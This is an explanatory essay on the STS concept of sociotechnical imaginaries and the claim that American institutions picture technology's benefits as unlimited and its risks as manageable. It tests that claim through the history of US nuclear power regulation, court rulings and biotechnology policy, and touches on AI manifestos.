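# Unlimited benefits and manageable risks: an American way of picturing technology, from nuclear power to artificial intelligence

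## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and what the American version claims

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a good future that people expect to reach through science and technology, and that governments or other institutions back with laws and money. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how research and machines affect politics and how politics affects them. Sheila Jasanoff of the Harvard Kennedy School and Sang-Hyun Kim, later of Hanyang University, introduced it in *Containing the Atom* (2009), an article comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.

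That article and Jasanoff's other comparisons of national science policy are the source of a general claim that American institutions picture the benefits of technology as unlimited and its risks as bounded and fixable. Anyone testing whether this claim holds for artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide what counts as an imaginary and what an American speech, law or news story would have to contain to contradict the claim.

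### The definitions of 2009 and 2015

In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim defined a sociotechnical imaginary as the forms of social life and social order that a people imagines together and that are reflected in the design and completion of "nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". On this definition, an imaginary belongs to a nation, and researchers can look for it in funded projects such as a reactor programme.

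Jasanoff replaced this wording six years later in her introduction to *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a book of case studies she edited with Kim. She calls imaginaries "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared ideas about the kind of society that is "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology".

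Under this definition, one person's vision does not qualify until others take it up. According to Matthew Paskins's review for the British Society for Literature and Science, the book's chapter on Cecil Rhodes traces how his personal scheme of mining, farming and racial separation grew into the infrastructure of a racist state. "Institutionally stabilized" excludes fashions, because agencies, courts or firms have to keep the vision going after its first supporters have lost interest. "Publicly performed" means that somebody acts the vision out before an audience, as President Eisenhower did in 1953 when he presented a vision of peaceful atomic energy to the United Nations. The Harvard STS Program, Jasanoff's research group, uses this example.

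The word "desirable" is also new, and it complicates the American claim. Jasanoff explains in her 2015 introduction that she puts good futures first because efforts to develop new technology rest on "positive visions of social progress"; fears accompany the hopes but do not start those efforts. A researcher using this definition will find promised benefits in every country's imaginaries, since a vision without them would not count. Glowing promises in American documents are therefore weak evidence of a distinctly American imaginary. The lack of any limit on the promises, together with the way Americans handle the risks, might be distinctive.

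The larger change was that Jasanoff now included "organized groups, such as corporations, social movements, and professional societies" among those who can hold an imaginary. In *Shaping the future* (2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne count this among the main theoretical advances of the 2015 version. But most of the book's chapters, as Paskins points out, still follow national lines. Exceptions are a chapter on the agricultural company Syngenta and another on South Korean social movements.

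If only nations hold imaginaries, the United States has one, and scholars need only describe it. But if companies and movements hold them too, several compete inside the country, and the American claim becomes one about which of them wins funding and gets written into law. As early as the grant proposal for their original project, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote that every society has competing imaginaries, and that some last longer at the national level because states control powerful means of forming a common identity.

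Including companies among the holders of imaginaries also changes how their statements serve as evidence. A company's statement about the future, once treated as commentary on a national vision, can now count as a performance of the company's own vision. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on corporate authority and artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most intellectual tasks), treats the chief executive's essay as a model case because the same prediction from an anonymous blogger would not carry the same weight. The example is convincing as evidence of performance, but an essay alone cannot show that anyone else shares the vision or that an institution has made it last, as the definition also requires. The paper also quotes the 2015 wording but dates it to 2009, which could lead readers to think that the nuclear article already covered companies as holders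 of imaginaries, when its subject was two states.

### How an imaginary differs from an agenda, a narrative and a frame

The American space programme of the 1960s shows how an imaginary differs from a policy agenda, a master narrative and a frame. A policy agenda is what officials plan to do and by when, such as a set number of launches and a landing before the end of the decade. A master narrative is a story about the past that gives the present its meaning, in this case the story of pioneers and the frontier. A frame is what a writer selects and emphasises to define a problem, its cause, its moral weight and its remedy. For example, a reporter might treat a lost spacecraft as a failure of management without questioning the purpose of the flight. The imaginary is the picture of the country that spaceflight should help create. People who share this picture may never spell it out, and it makes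 the agenda look like common sense.

The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit, less issue-specific, and less politically accountable than frames and agendas. It also describes them as more forward-looking than master narratives and less dependent on historical memory.

The programme also distinguishes imaginaries from "media packages", a term from the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani for the clusters of arguments and images through which the media present an issue. Imaginaries also involve the exercise of state power, both in choosing, funding and building projects and in dealing with people who object. For example, an official who lets villagers dispute the strength of a planned dam, but not whether the valley needs one, is acting on an imaginary that nobody has stated.

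Scholars who discuss imaginaries often use Jasanoff's related idea of co-production, the theme of *States of Knowledge* (2004). It holds that people's ways of knowing the world and their ways of organising it shape each other. When a government founds a safety agency, for example, the inspectors need hazards they can measure, and their measurements then justify the agency.

In her 2005 book *Designs on Nature*, Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemology" for the ways a nation publicly tests claims before acting on them. When deciding whether a technology is safe enough, Americans leave much of this testing to open contests between rival experts, often in court, while Germans rely more on committees that represent many social groups.

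### The American pattern and four checks

Jasanoff and colleagues gave an early and fairly direct description of the pattern in the grant proposal. In the United States, they wrote, "the benefits of innovation and change are not questioned", and policymakers presume that growth will improve the welfare of all citizens. They found little American discussion comparable to the European debate over a "fourth hurdle", a demand that innovators demonstrate a likely benefit to society. American policymakers largely see risks as "limited to physical or environmental harms" and all but ignore threats to social order or ways of life.

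Jasanoff traces the optimism to the end of the Second World War. In *Governing innovation* (2009), she reads Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president, *Science – The Endless Frontier*, as an unwritten contract. The federal government would pay for research that scientists largely governed themselves, and the nation would get endless discoveries in return. Bush did not discuss how products would reach the market, but the understanding was that regulators would step in at that point and reject any that failed their tests of safety or efficacy.

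None of this quite amounts to "unlimited benefits and manageable risks". A benefit that nobody questions may still be modest. "Bounded" could mean that officials recognise only certain kinds of harm, that somebody has capped the damage, or that a remedy is available. The proposal supports the first reading and contains little about the others. It also describes its country sketches as preliminary expectations for the project to test and refine. Jasanoff wrote in the 2009 essay that the assumptions behind the postwar contract were no longer axiomatic after the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the damage to the ozone layer. By her account, the pattern may therefore describe the America of 1950 better than that of 2009.

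This claim is too loose to test without a fixed set of questions. Four are enough, and a reader can ask them of any text. Does the writer describe the benefits as limited? Does the writer describe the risks as limited? Does the writer treat a named remedy as enough? Who bears the loss if the remedy fails?

The question about losses comes from Jasanoff and Kim's later work on energy policy. Their abstract, in the Harvard STS Program's *Work in Progress*, describes an American approach to nuclear power, coal and biofuels that "privatized the benefits while nationalizing the risks". They argue that because the state underwrites the losses, the public stops noticing them.

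This invented sentence fits the pattern: "AI will transform every branch of medicine, and testing before release will take care of the occasional wrong diagnosis." The table breaks it down and pairs each answer with an invented wording that would break the pattern.

| Check | The invented sentence | A wording that breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Does the writer limit the benefits? | No. The promise covers "every branch of medicine". | "AI will speed up the reading of scans and change little else." |
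| Does the writer limit the risks? | Yes. The only harm is an "occasional wrong diagnosis". | "Nobody can say how many patients it will harm, or how badly." |
| Does the writer treat a named remedy as enough? | Yes. Testing "will take care of" the errors. | "Testing will catch some errors and miss others." |
| Who bears the loss if the remedy fails? | No answer. The misdiagnosed patient never appears. | "The developer must pay every patient it harms." |

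Whether an article fits the pattern depends mostly on whether it offers a sufficient fix, however frightening or mild it is. Sentiment, or how positive or negative a text's tone is, is therefore a poor substitute for the checks.

Three real texts from the United States show how much the answers can differ. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen with statements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms to marginalised communities. For the comparison, they used their own questions about the future each author wants, who wins and loses, technology's place in history, and how much choice people still have.

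Andreessen matches the pattern almost perfectly on the four checks. He sees technology as a source of unlimited growth and holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. MIRI sets no upper limit on the risk and proposes halting AI development or restricting it severely by international agreement. DAIR wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. The pattern therefore has rivals within the United States, but three manifestos cannot show which picture dominates, because none of them is a statute or a budget.

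### Why the method is comparison

People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* gives this as the reason for comparing countries, since a society's assumptions become visible next to a society that doesn't share them.

Jasanoff and colleagues describe the case of Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean scientist who was found to have fabricated results in his research on human stem cells. In one poll, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it possessed the "indigenous technology". Foreign observers attributed this to nationalism. They reply that stem cells carried national hopes in other countries too, in a different form. In Germany, the debate was between hopes of national renewal and the danger of treating human beings as instruments. In the United States, some defended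 science against religious fundamentalism and others disputed the right to life. Unlike the South Korean case, the American dispute had little to do with catching up with another country.

The proposal's table of such contrasts lists, under political and social risks, "falling behind" for South Korea, "lawless innovation" for Germany, and terrorism and over-regulation for the United States. Over-regulation complicates the American pattern, because law is one of the remedies that should make risks manageable, yet too much of it is listed here as a risk.

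This kind of comparison is a way to interpret meanings, not to isolate causes. The study was planned to follow an old technology (nuclear power), a current one (stem cells) and an emerging one (nanotechnology) through three democracies with market-oriented policies and long records of technological controversy. A habit that recurs in all three fields is better evidence of a national imaginary than a single case would be. The weak point is selection, because a scholar who picks the speeches and court rulings can find the pattern she expects. Official texts also favour the outlook of elites, as the Harvard STS Program concedes.

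Evidence against the American pattern would include a series of influential American texts whose authors describe the benefits as limited or admit that no remedy for the risks is adequate, especially if Congress or the courts then acted on that view. A rival imaginary within the country, with comparable funding and legal support, would also count against it.

The pattern would also not be distinctively American if officials elsewhere gave the same answers. Oldenburg and Papyshev, reviewing earlier research, report that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, though their plans for it differ. But calling AI inevitable doesn't mean claiming that its benefits are unlimited, so the finding casts some doubt on whether the pattern is American but doesn't refute it.

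The test also has to allow for counterexamples. A critic who counts every promise as "unlimited benefits" and every warning as "manageable risks" will never find one. A warning has to count against the pattern when its author offers no remedy, or offers one but calls it insufficient.

### Carrying the idea into the news

Jasanoff and Kim deliberately left newspapers and other mass media out of their 2009 article, *Containing the Atom*, though they grant in a footnote that mass media play "critically important roles" in articulating imaginaries. Gamson and Modigliani had found that the media seldom used the image of the mushroom cloud during a ten-year period that included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. In another footnote, Jasanoff and Kim call this observation misleading. They cite about 40,800 results from a Google image search and add, following the historian Spencer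 Weart, that people can connect the bomb with the reactor without an explicit picture.

The search result is poor evidence about news coverage from decades earlier. The point they take from Weart is better. Reporters may never print the assumptions they share most completely with their readers, so counting words may be a poor way to measure an imaginary.

Other researchers have nonetheless looked for imaginaries in newspapers. In *AI anxiety*, Wang, Downey and Yang applied topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to nine newspapers in Britain, China and India. This approach has some support. The Harvard STS Program lists media reports among the usable sources, along with legislative hearings and judicial opinions, and Paskins complains that the contributors to the 2015 book pay almost no attention to how newspapers and other media help to maintain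 imaginaries.

Officials, executives and their critics perform their visions in the news, and reporters decide whom to quote and which objections to print. A count of news stories can therefore show which visions circulate and how much dissent appears alongside them. Showing that the United States holds one of those visions, under either definition, also requires evidence from budgets, statutes and courts, because editors do not fund laboratories or write liability law.

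## 1945 to 1983: how nuclear power was presented as containable

Nuclear power in the United States was a good founding case for the idea of an imaginary because it left behind budgets, statutes and court rulings as well as speeches. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim argue that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a "potentially runaway technology". They call the state's work containment, a word that diplomats of the 1950s used for limiting Soviet expansion and engineers used for the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Jasanoff and Kim extend the term to the effort to keep nuclear material, accidents and public fear within set limits.

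Presenting nuclear power as containable meant dealing with a great deal of fear. The United States had introduced the world to atomic energy by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A year later, Congress made the whole field a government monopoly.

### Eisenhower's peaceful atom

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations, President Eisenhower (1953) spoke at length about the bomb before turning to peacetime uses of the same material. He counted 42 American test explosions since 1945 and warned that no amount of spending on defence could guarantee "absolute safety" against a surprise attack. He then said the weapon had to pass from soldiers to people able to "strip its military casing" and put it to peaceful use.

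The image suggests that the bomb is only a wrapper and that the material inside is harmless in the right hands. This is somewhat misleading, since reactors also make plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Eisenhower's plan followed from the image. Governments would give uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it, guard it and share it out for farming, medicine and electricity. The Eisenhower Library describes the aim as turning the atom from a scourge into a benefit, and credits the speech with a series of peaceful programmes. Eisenhower also described fear as a problem, and wanted to "hasten the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear".

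Judged by the four checks, Eisenhower's speech fits the American pattern only in part. He put no limit on the benefits and promised "abundant electrical energy" to parts of the world that lacked it. The only peacetime risk he discussed was that somebody might seize the agency's stock, and he said "the ingenuity of our scientists" would protect against this. He did not mention reactor accidents or radioactive waste, so he did not need to say who would pay for them. He was blunt about nuclear war, though, and offered no technical fix for it.

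### The Price-Anderson Act: who would pay

Congress ended the government monopoly in 1954 and invited private companies to build and own reactors under federal licence, but the companies hesitated. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), their spokesmen repeatedly told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that the companies would leave the field unless Congress limited their liability for one.

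Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A reactor owner had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, about $60 million at the time. If the damage exceeded that, the federal government would pay up to another $500 million. Neither the owner nor anyone else at fault, such as the maker of a faulty valve, was liable for damage beyond the combined $560 million.

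A 1966 amendment made the companies waive most legal defences after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove negligence. A 1975 amendment required all reactor owners to contribute after an accident at any one plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set the contribution at $5 million per reactor, or $315 million for the 63 reactors then running. Private insurers were by then willing to cover $140 million, which left the government responsible for the remaining $105 million below the cap.

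The table shows how these rules would apply to an accident causing $300 million of damage and to one causing $14 billion, the highest figure the Court took from a federal safety study.

| Who pays, in millions of dollars | $300 million accident, 1957 rules | $300 million accident, 1978 rules | $14 billion accident, 1978 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| All reactor owners together | 0 | 160 | 315 |
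| Federal government | 240 | 0 | 105 |
| Victims, unless Congress votes more money | 0 | 0 | 13,440 |

Jasanoff and Kim's later phrase "nationalizing the risks" describes 1957 well, when taxpayers would have covered four-fifths of a $300 million accident. By 1978 they would have covered none of an accident that size. People who lived near the plant still bore the risk of losses above the cap. In a $14 billion accident, the fund would have met 4 per cent of the loss. Residents could not easily insure themselves. An expert told the trial court in the *Duke Power* case that the nuclear industry had used up the private market's entire capacity for such cover.

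Congress had not based the $560 million on an estimate of damage. Representative Chet Holifield, who had helped to write the law, told a hearing in 1974 that "we set an arbitrary figure". Congress left the figure unchanged while consumer prices more than doubled. For damage above that amount, it promised in 1975 to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate", which left a future Congress to decide what to do. The Supreme Court found reassurance in a precedent, the relief act for victims of the 1947 fertiliser explosion in Texas City, although Congress did not pass that act until 1955.

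The cap did rise in the end. *Containing the Atom* puts the total American figure at about $10 billion by the 2000s.

### Putting odds on a meltdown

The $14 billion estimate came from the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Its analysts started with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and asked whether each safety system in turn would work. They assigned a probability to each outcome and multiplied the probabilities along each chain of failures. Then they estimated how much radioactivity each chain would release and how it would affect people downwind.

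The Supreme Court quoted two of the results. Each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of an accident causing nearly $100 million in property damage and minor health effects. It had a one in a billion chance per year of an accident causing nearly $14 billion in property damage, 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 early illnesses.

Multiplying damage by probability gives an expected annual cost per reactor of $5,000 for the smaller accident and $14 for the catastrophe. An official who trusted the second figure had little reason to worry about the cap, and Congress trusted estimates of this kind. A 1975 Senate report gave the lower estimated odds of an accident as a key reason for keeping the cap at $560 million.

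A great deal therefore depended on the one-in-a-billion estimate. Experience could not confirm it, because with 63 reactors such an accident would be expected only about once in 16 million years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a critical review of the study in 1976. Two years later, a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. That March, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down.

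The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports both sides of the argument over whether nuclear power could be contained. It discredited the confidence of the 1970s, but the containment building held. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the liability cap.

### Four rulings and what they decided

Jasanoff and Kim treat four Supreme Court cases as part of the containment of nuclear power. The Court ruled against people who had doubts about nuclear power in all four, but its opinions did not go so far as to find the technology safe and its opponents irrational.

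In *Duke Power*, two local organisations and 40 people living near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the liability cap and won at trial. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the judge found that the cap irrationally placed the cost of accidents "on only a few citizens". He also called the neighbours' present fear "objectively reasonable".

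The Supreme Court reversed him without a dissent. It asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, and it held that a cap was a rational way to attract private companies. It did not overturn the finding about fear. Chief Justice Burger acknowledged that $560 million might not be enough, writing that "the hard truth is that no one can ever know". He relied instead on a larger accident being unlikely and on Congress's promise of more help. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) called his opinion "most unprincipled" and placed it in a series of rulings in which the justices had deferred to the regulator.

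The next two cases concerned waste. When the owner of a plant in Vernon, Vermont, applied for an operating licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the hearing to cover the disposal of the plant's radioactive waste. The licensing board refused. The AEC then decided to settle the matter for every plant. After a two-day hearing in 1973, without cross-examination, it adopted a table of numbers that licensing boards would use to weigh the costs and benefits of each application.

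An appeals court found the procedure inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, with Justice Rehnquist (1978) writing for all seven participating justices. He wrote that Congress had set the procedures that judges could require of an agency making rules in 1946, and that judges could add to them only in extremely rare circumstances. His tone was harsh, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) highlighted his phrase "judicial intervention run riot". He did not decide whether a regulator could ignore waste, because the NRC had by then accepted that it had to consider it.

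In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed how the NRC had estimated the environmental effects of nuclear waste. The agency's table listed the long-term effect of buried waste as zero, on the assumption that nothing would leak after the repository was sealed. The agency admitted that water might get in, for example after an earthquake or careless drilling, and called the evidence that it would find a good site "tentative but favorable". It argued that another entry made up for any optimism, because the table also assumed that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the repository closed. But a pessimistic estimate for the first twenty years does nothing to protect someone who drinks the groundwater thousands of years later.

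The appeals court had objected that, because every licensing board had to use the same figure of zero for leakage, doubt about leakage could never count against any plant. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, again without dissent. It held that the agency had disclosed the uncertainties and given reasons why they should not decide an individual licence, and that a court should be "at its most deferential" towards predictions "at the frontiers of science". It also noted that nobody in the case thought the uncertainties trivial. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quoted a blunter reading of the zero, that it meant "no impact at all on the human race" for at least 250,000 years.

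### Keeping fear out of the review

The fourth case came out of Three Mile Island. The undamaged first reactor had been shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, and its owner wanted to restart it. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), a residents' group, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological distress and damage the surrounding towns by keeping businesses and professional people away. PANE wanted the NRC to weigh these harms under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

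In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), Justice Rehnquist wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not have to consider whether restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island would harm residents' psychological health. He accepted that such effects can count under the National Environmental Policy Act, but he objected to the chain of causes in this case. The restart would create a risk, residents would perceive it, and the perception would make them ill. The chain would have been shorter if the plant's noise had made them ill. He reasoned that a risk has not yet happened in the physical world, so an illness caused by perceiving it is too remote from any change in the environment.

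He also objected on practical grounds that agencies would have to hire psychiatric experts and tell real illness from dislike of a policy, which he thought would take money and staff from the protection of air and water. Yet he added that the justices did not mean to "denigrate the fears of PANE's members". An appeals judge who opposed the group's claim in *People Against Nuclear Energy v United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982) had objected more bluntly that agencies would have to take account of public fears however "scientifically ignorant" they were.

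Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the claim that Americans recognise only certain kinds of risk. The NRC had studied the chance of an accident, the warm water going into the river and the extra fog from the cooling towers. The law did not cover the fear in the towns or the weakening of their institutions. Residents could still take these concerns to a congressman, and Rehnquist recommended the political process for that purpose.

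California had already used the political process in 1976, when its legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a working method for disposing of high-level waste. The day after the PANE decision, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in a case that Jasanoff and Kim leave out. The justices held that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs", and that the states could decide whether a plant made economic sense.

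This is a counterexample of the kind the four checks are meant to catch. California, a large state, refused to treat a promised remedy as enough, put its refusal into law, and won in the U.S. Supreme Court, but on economic grounds. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, so to uphold the law the Court had to accept that California was worried about cost, because a plant with no place for its waste might become an expensive mistake. California could therefore stop a reactor over the same uncertainty that the NRC had entered in its table as zero, provided that the state described it as a financial matter.

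### Waste for 10,000 years

The plan for a permanent repository extended containment furthest into the future. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which President Reagan signed in January 1983, committed the government to burying the waste from commercial reactors deep underground. Five years later Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The "tentative but favorable" evidence in the *Baltimore Gas* case concerned a repository in salt beds, whereas Yucca Mountain consists of volcanic rock.

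In 2001 the EPA limited the radiation that people living near Yucca Mountain could receive over the following 10,000 years, a period about twice as long as writing has existed. In 2004 an appeals court threw out the 10,000-year cut-off because it departed from the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had said that doses might peak much later. The EPA then extended the period to a million years. Nevada kept fighting the project, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon it.

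In March 1999 the government began burying some waste from the weapons programme in a salt repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Jasanoff and Kim note in *Containing the Atom* that planners of the military site had no civilian population to placate at the start. They add that the Department of Energy still concedes that people might one day dig into the site by accident, and has had to design permanent markers to warn them off.

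### South Korea and the fear of not developing

By contrast, *Containing the Atom* sums up South Korea's dominant imaginary of nuclear power as "atoms for development". The country had come out of colonial rule and war extremely poor, and its leaders worried most that it would fail to develop. As early as January 1947, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* was running a series of columns titled "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland".

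Eisenhower's distinction between nuclear weapons and nuclear power mattered less in South Korea. A physicist who helped lead the country's early nuclear programme recalled that President Syngman Rhee asked him in 1957 whether Korea could build atomic bombs. Park Chung Hee, who took power in 1961, made science a duty of the state. His authoritarian constitution of 1972 included an article on developing science and technology for the national economy.

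South Korea also capped liability, so a cap alone cannot make the American case distinctive. In 1975 the Korean limit was 3 billion won, or about $6.2 million, roughly a ninetieth of the American one. But Korea did not have the long public argument over whether the limit was fair, which in the United States included hearings, expert witnesses and a trial judge's ruling that struck the limit down.

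Koreans did worry about accidents. National newspapers ran several articles on the safety of the country's own plants in the week after Three Mile Island, and by 1988 two planned reactors had become a hot topic in the National Assembly. In response, the government invited foreign experts to check the design and later set up a foundation to calm public concern. When it needed a site for nuclear waste, it offered the host region development in the form of $300 million, an annual fee and the headquarters of the state nuclear company.

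The contrast is persuasive, but the two countries differed in more than their imaginaries. South Korea was under authoritarian rule until 1987, and open opposition could be dangerous during that time. Much of the protest came afterward. Some people who seemed to share the Korean vision may have disagreed but kept quiet.

### The media packages

If officials had contained nuclear fear, little of it should have appeared in the news. Gamson and Modigliani tested a similar idea in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They studied television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 until after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and sorted the coverage into media packages.

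The "progress" package had almost no rivals for a quarter of a century. It presented nuclear power as a tool for economic growth and the choice as one between using the atom for war and using it for peace, much as Eisenhower had put it. This view was so well established that a partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 attracted very little coverage. Rivals appeared during the 1970s. Supporters added an argument about independence from foreign oil. Critics wrote that the industry was accountable to nobody, that reactors cost too much, or that solar power and conservation were better. Another package, "runaway", presented nuclear power as something that people had started and could no longer control. It was prominent in cartoons after Three Mile Island.

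Jasanoff and Kim's objection about the mushroom cloud does not affect the main finding, which complicates a simple version of their argument. By 1979, along with the government's assurances, mainstream American media were carrying cartoons of a reactor as a monster that had broken its chain. Such an image puts no limit on the risk and offers no remedy. Containment is therefore a better description of what officials and judges were trying to do than of what the public was seeing.

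### Why the building stopped

Containment did not keep the industry growing either. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, and cancelled many they had already ordered. In 1983, the year the NRC won two of its Supreme Court cases, the Washington Public Power Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to build two reactors.

Fear was only part of the reason. Orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island because demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Stricter safety rules after the accident raised costs further. Most existing plants kept running, and the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985. The regulator's victories protected the licences but did not oblige banks to lend or a town in Nevada to agree.

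Nuclear power did not gain lasting acceptance in the United States, even though it had a regulator, a compensation fund, published odds of an accident and favorable Supreme Court rulings. This is evidence against an inference people sometimes draw from the American pattern, that citizens will accept a technology if they hear that experts have its risks under control.

### Were the benefits ever unlimited?

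Most of the evidence that nuclear power was presented as having unlimited benefits comes from its early promoters. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, told a meeting of science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", though historians disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion. The publisher's blurb for Byrne's *Governing the Atom* describes promoters as offering "limitless, low-cost energy", but it was written in retrospect and is weak evidence of what any official said.

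In the legal record, officials seldom described the benefits at all. A licensing dispute over two reactors at Midland, Michigan, which reached the Supreme Court together with *Vermont Yankee*, shows how they avoided it. Opponents argued that the owner should consider saving energy before building anything. The licensing board replied that it was "beyond our province" to ask whether Americans' customary uses of electricity were proper. It took the demand as given, and with it the benefit of meeting the demand. (The owner abandoned the reactors in 1984, after spending billions of dollars on them.)

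The history of nuclear power is good evidence that Americans pictured a dangerous technology as governable. It is weaker evidence that they pictured the benefits as unlimited, because the support for that comes from some speeches in the 1950s and a habit of not asking whether the benefits would come. In *Vermont Yankee*, Rehnquist wrote that nuclear energy might one day be a cheap and safe source of power "or it may not", but that Congress had chosen to try it and courts should let the experiment continue. Even the companies that Congress set out to attract could not be sure the plants would make a profit, according to the Supreme Court.

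## 1984 to 2015: from nuclear power to a general American pattern

Nuclear power began as a weapon and a government monopoly, as few other industries have, so its history alone cannot show how Americans picture technology in general. Jasanoff's broader claim also rests on her comparisons of biotechnology policy in Britain, Germany and the United States, and on a 2013 article in which she and Kim extended their analysis from nuclear power to energy as a whole.

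### Sorting the products of biotechnology

In May 1984 a federal judge stopped scientists at the University of California from spraying potato plants with a bacterium they had altered to reduce frost damage. He found that the National Institutes of Health had approved the trial without properly studying its environmental effects. The scientists ran the trial three years later. By then the Reagan administration had decided, in its Coordinated Framework of 1986, that biotechnology needed no new law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would check a modified tomato as it checked other foods, and the EPA would check a modified microbe that killed insects as it checked other pesticides.

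In the comparisons behind *Designs on Nature*, Jasanoff describes the American, British and German approaches as product, process and programme, respectively. American agencies assessed the product. British officials treated genetic modification itself as a reason for care and asked an expert committee to judge each release into the environment. German critics questioned the whole programme, the joint effort of state, scientists and industry, because the Nazi state had put biology to murderous use. In 1989 a court in Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from running a plant that made insulin with modified bacteria, because parliament had never authorised genetic engineering, which it did the next year.

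The Lenape potato is a good argument for the American rule. American breeders produced it by ordinary crossing and released it in the 1960s, then withdrew it because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Rules that covered only genetically engineered crops would have missed the problem. But a regulator who considers only whether a potato is safe to eat has no reason to consider who will own the seed, or whether farmers want to depend on its owner.

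Jasanoff also examines how such rules sort new things into those officials can manage and those a society finds intolerable. Britain, Germany and the United States drew this line in different places for human embryos in the laboratory. In 1990 the British Parliament allowed licensed research on embryos up to fourteen days after fertilisation, while the German parliament made such research a crime. Since 1996 Congress has refused to pay for research that destroys embryos, but it has never stopped private laboratories from doing it. This compromise is consistent with the American habit of leaving private enterprise alone. However, Congress was responding to a moral objection, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American policymakers notice only physical and environmental harms.

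*Citizens at Risk* (Jasanoff, 2002) observed that even closely similar Western societies cannot agree on how severe technology's risks are or what to do about them. European countries were reluctant to accept genetically modified food that Americans considered safe, while Americans worried about other risks. This is a more modest claim than the claim that Americans generally see technology's risks as manageable. It suggests that Americans choose different things to fear and may still fear some of them a great deal.

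### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff (2003) writes in *Technologies of Humility* that American writers have often blamed technological failures on avoidable error, especially in large organisations. If a failure was avoidable, the obvious remedy is better management, and people can keep believing that the technology is manageable. She contrasts this view with that of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that the ordinary scientific and technical work of modern societies creates risks.

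At least one prominent American, the sociologist Charles Perrow, does not fit the contrast. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Jasanoff cites, he used Three Mile Island to argue that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave operators little time to react. Adding a safety device makes such a system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power.

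Jasanoff herself criticized the methods officials use to predict and control risk, such as quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she called technologies of hubris. She argued that analysts concentrate on what they can measure, that relying on their numbers can prevent political debate, and that critics who dispute the starting assumptions struggle to be heard. The Reactor Safety Study is a fair example, since Congress relied on estimates of this kind to keep the liability cap.

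She used the term "technologies of humility" for institutional habits that would make officials face what they do not know. She proposed that they examine four subjects: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For the restart of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, for instance, framing would mean asking whether the issue was only the chance of another accident or also whether the towns could live beside the plant. Under vulnerability, officials would look for the people least able to cope, such as those without a car in an evacuation. Under distribution, they would ask who would use the electricity and who would live next to the cooling towers. Under learning, they would compare what different people had concluded from the 1979 accident. Engineers might have concluded that operators needed better training, and residents that they should distrust the company.

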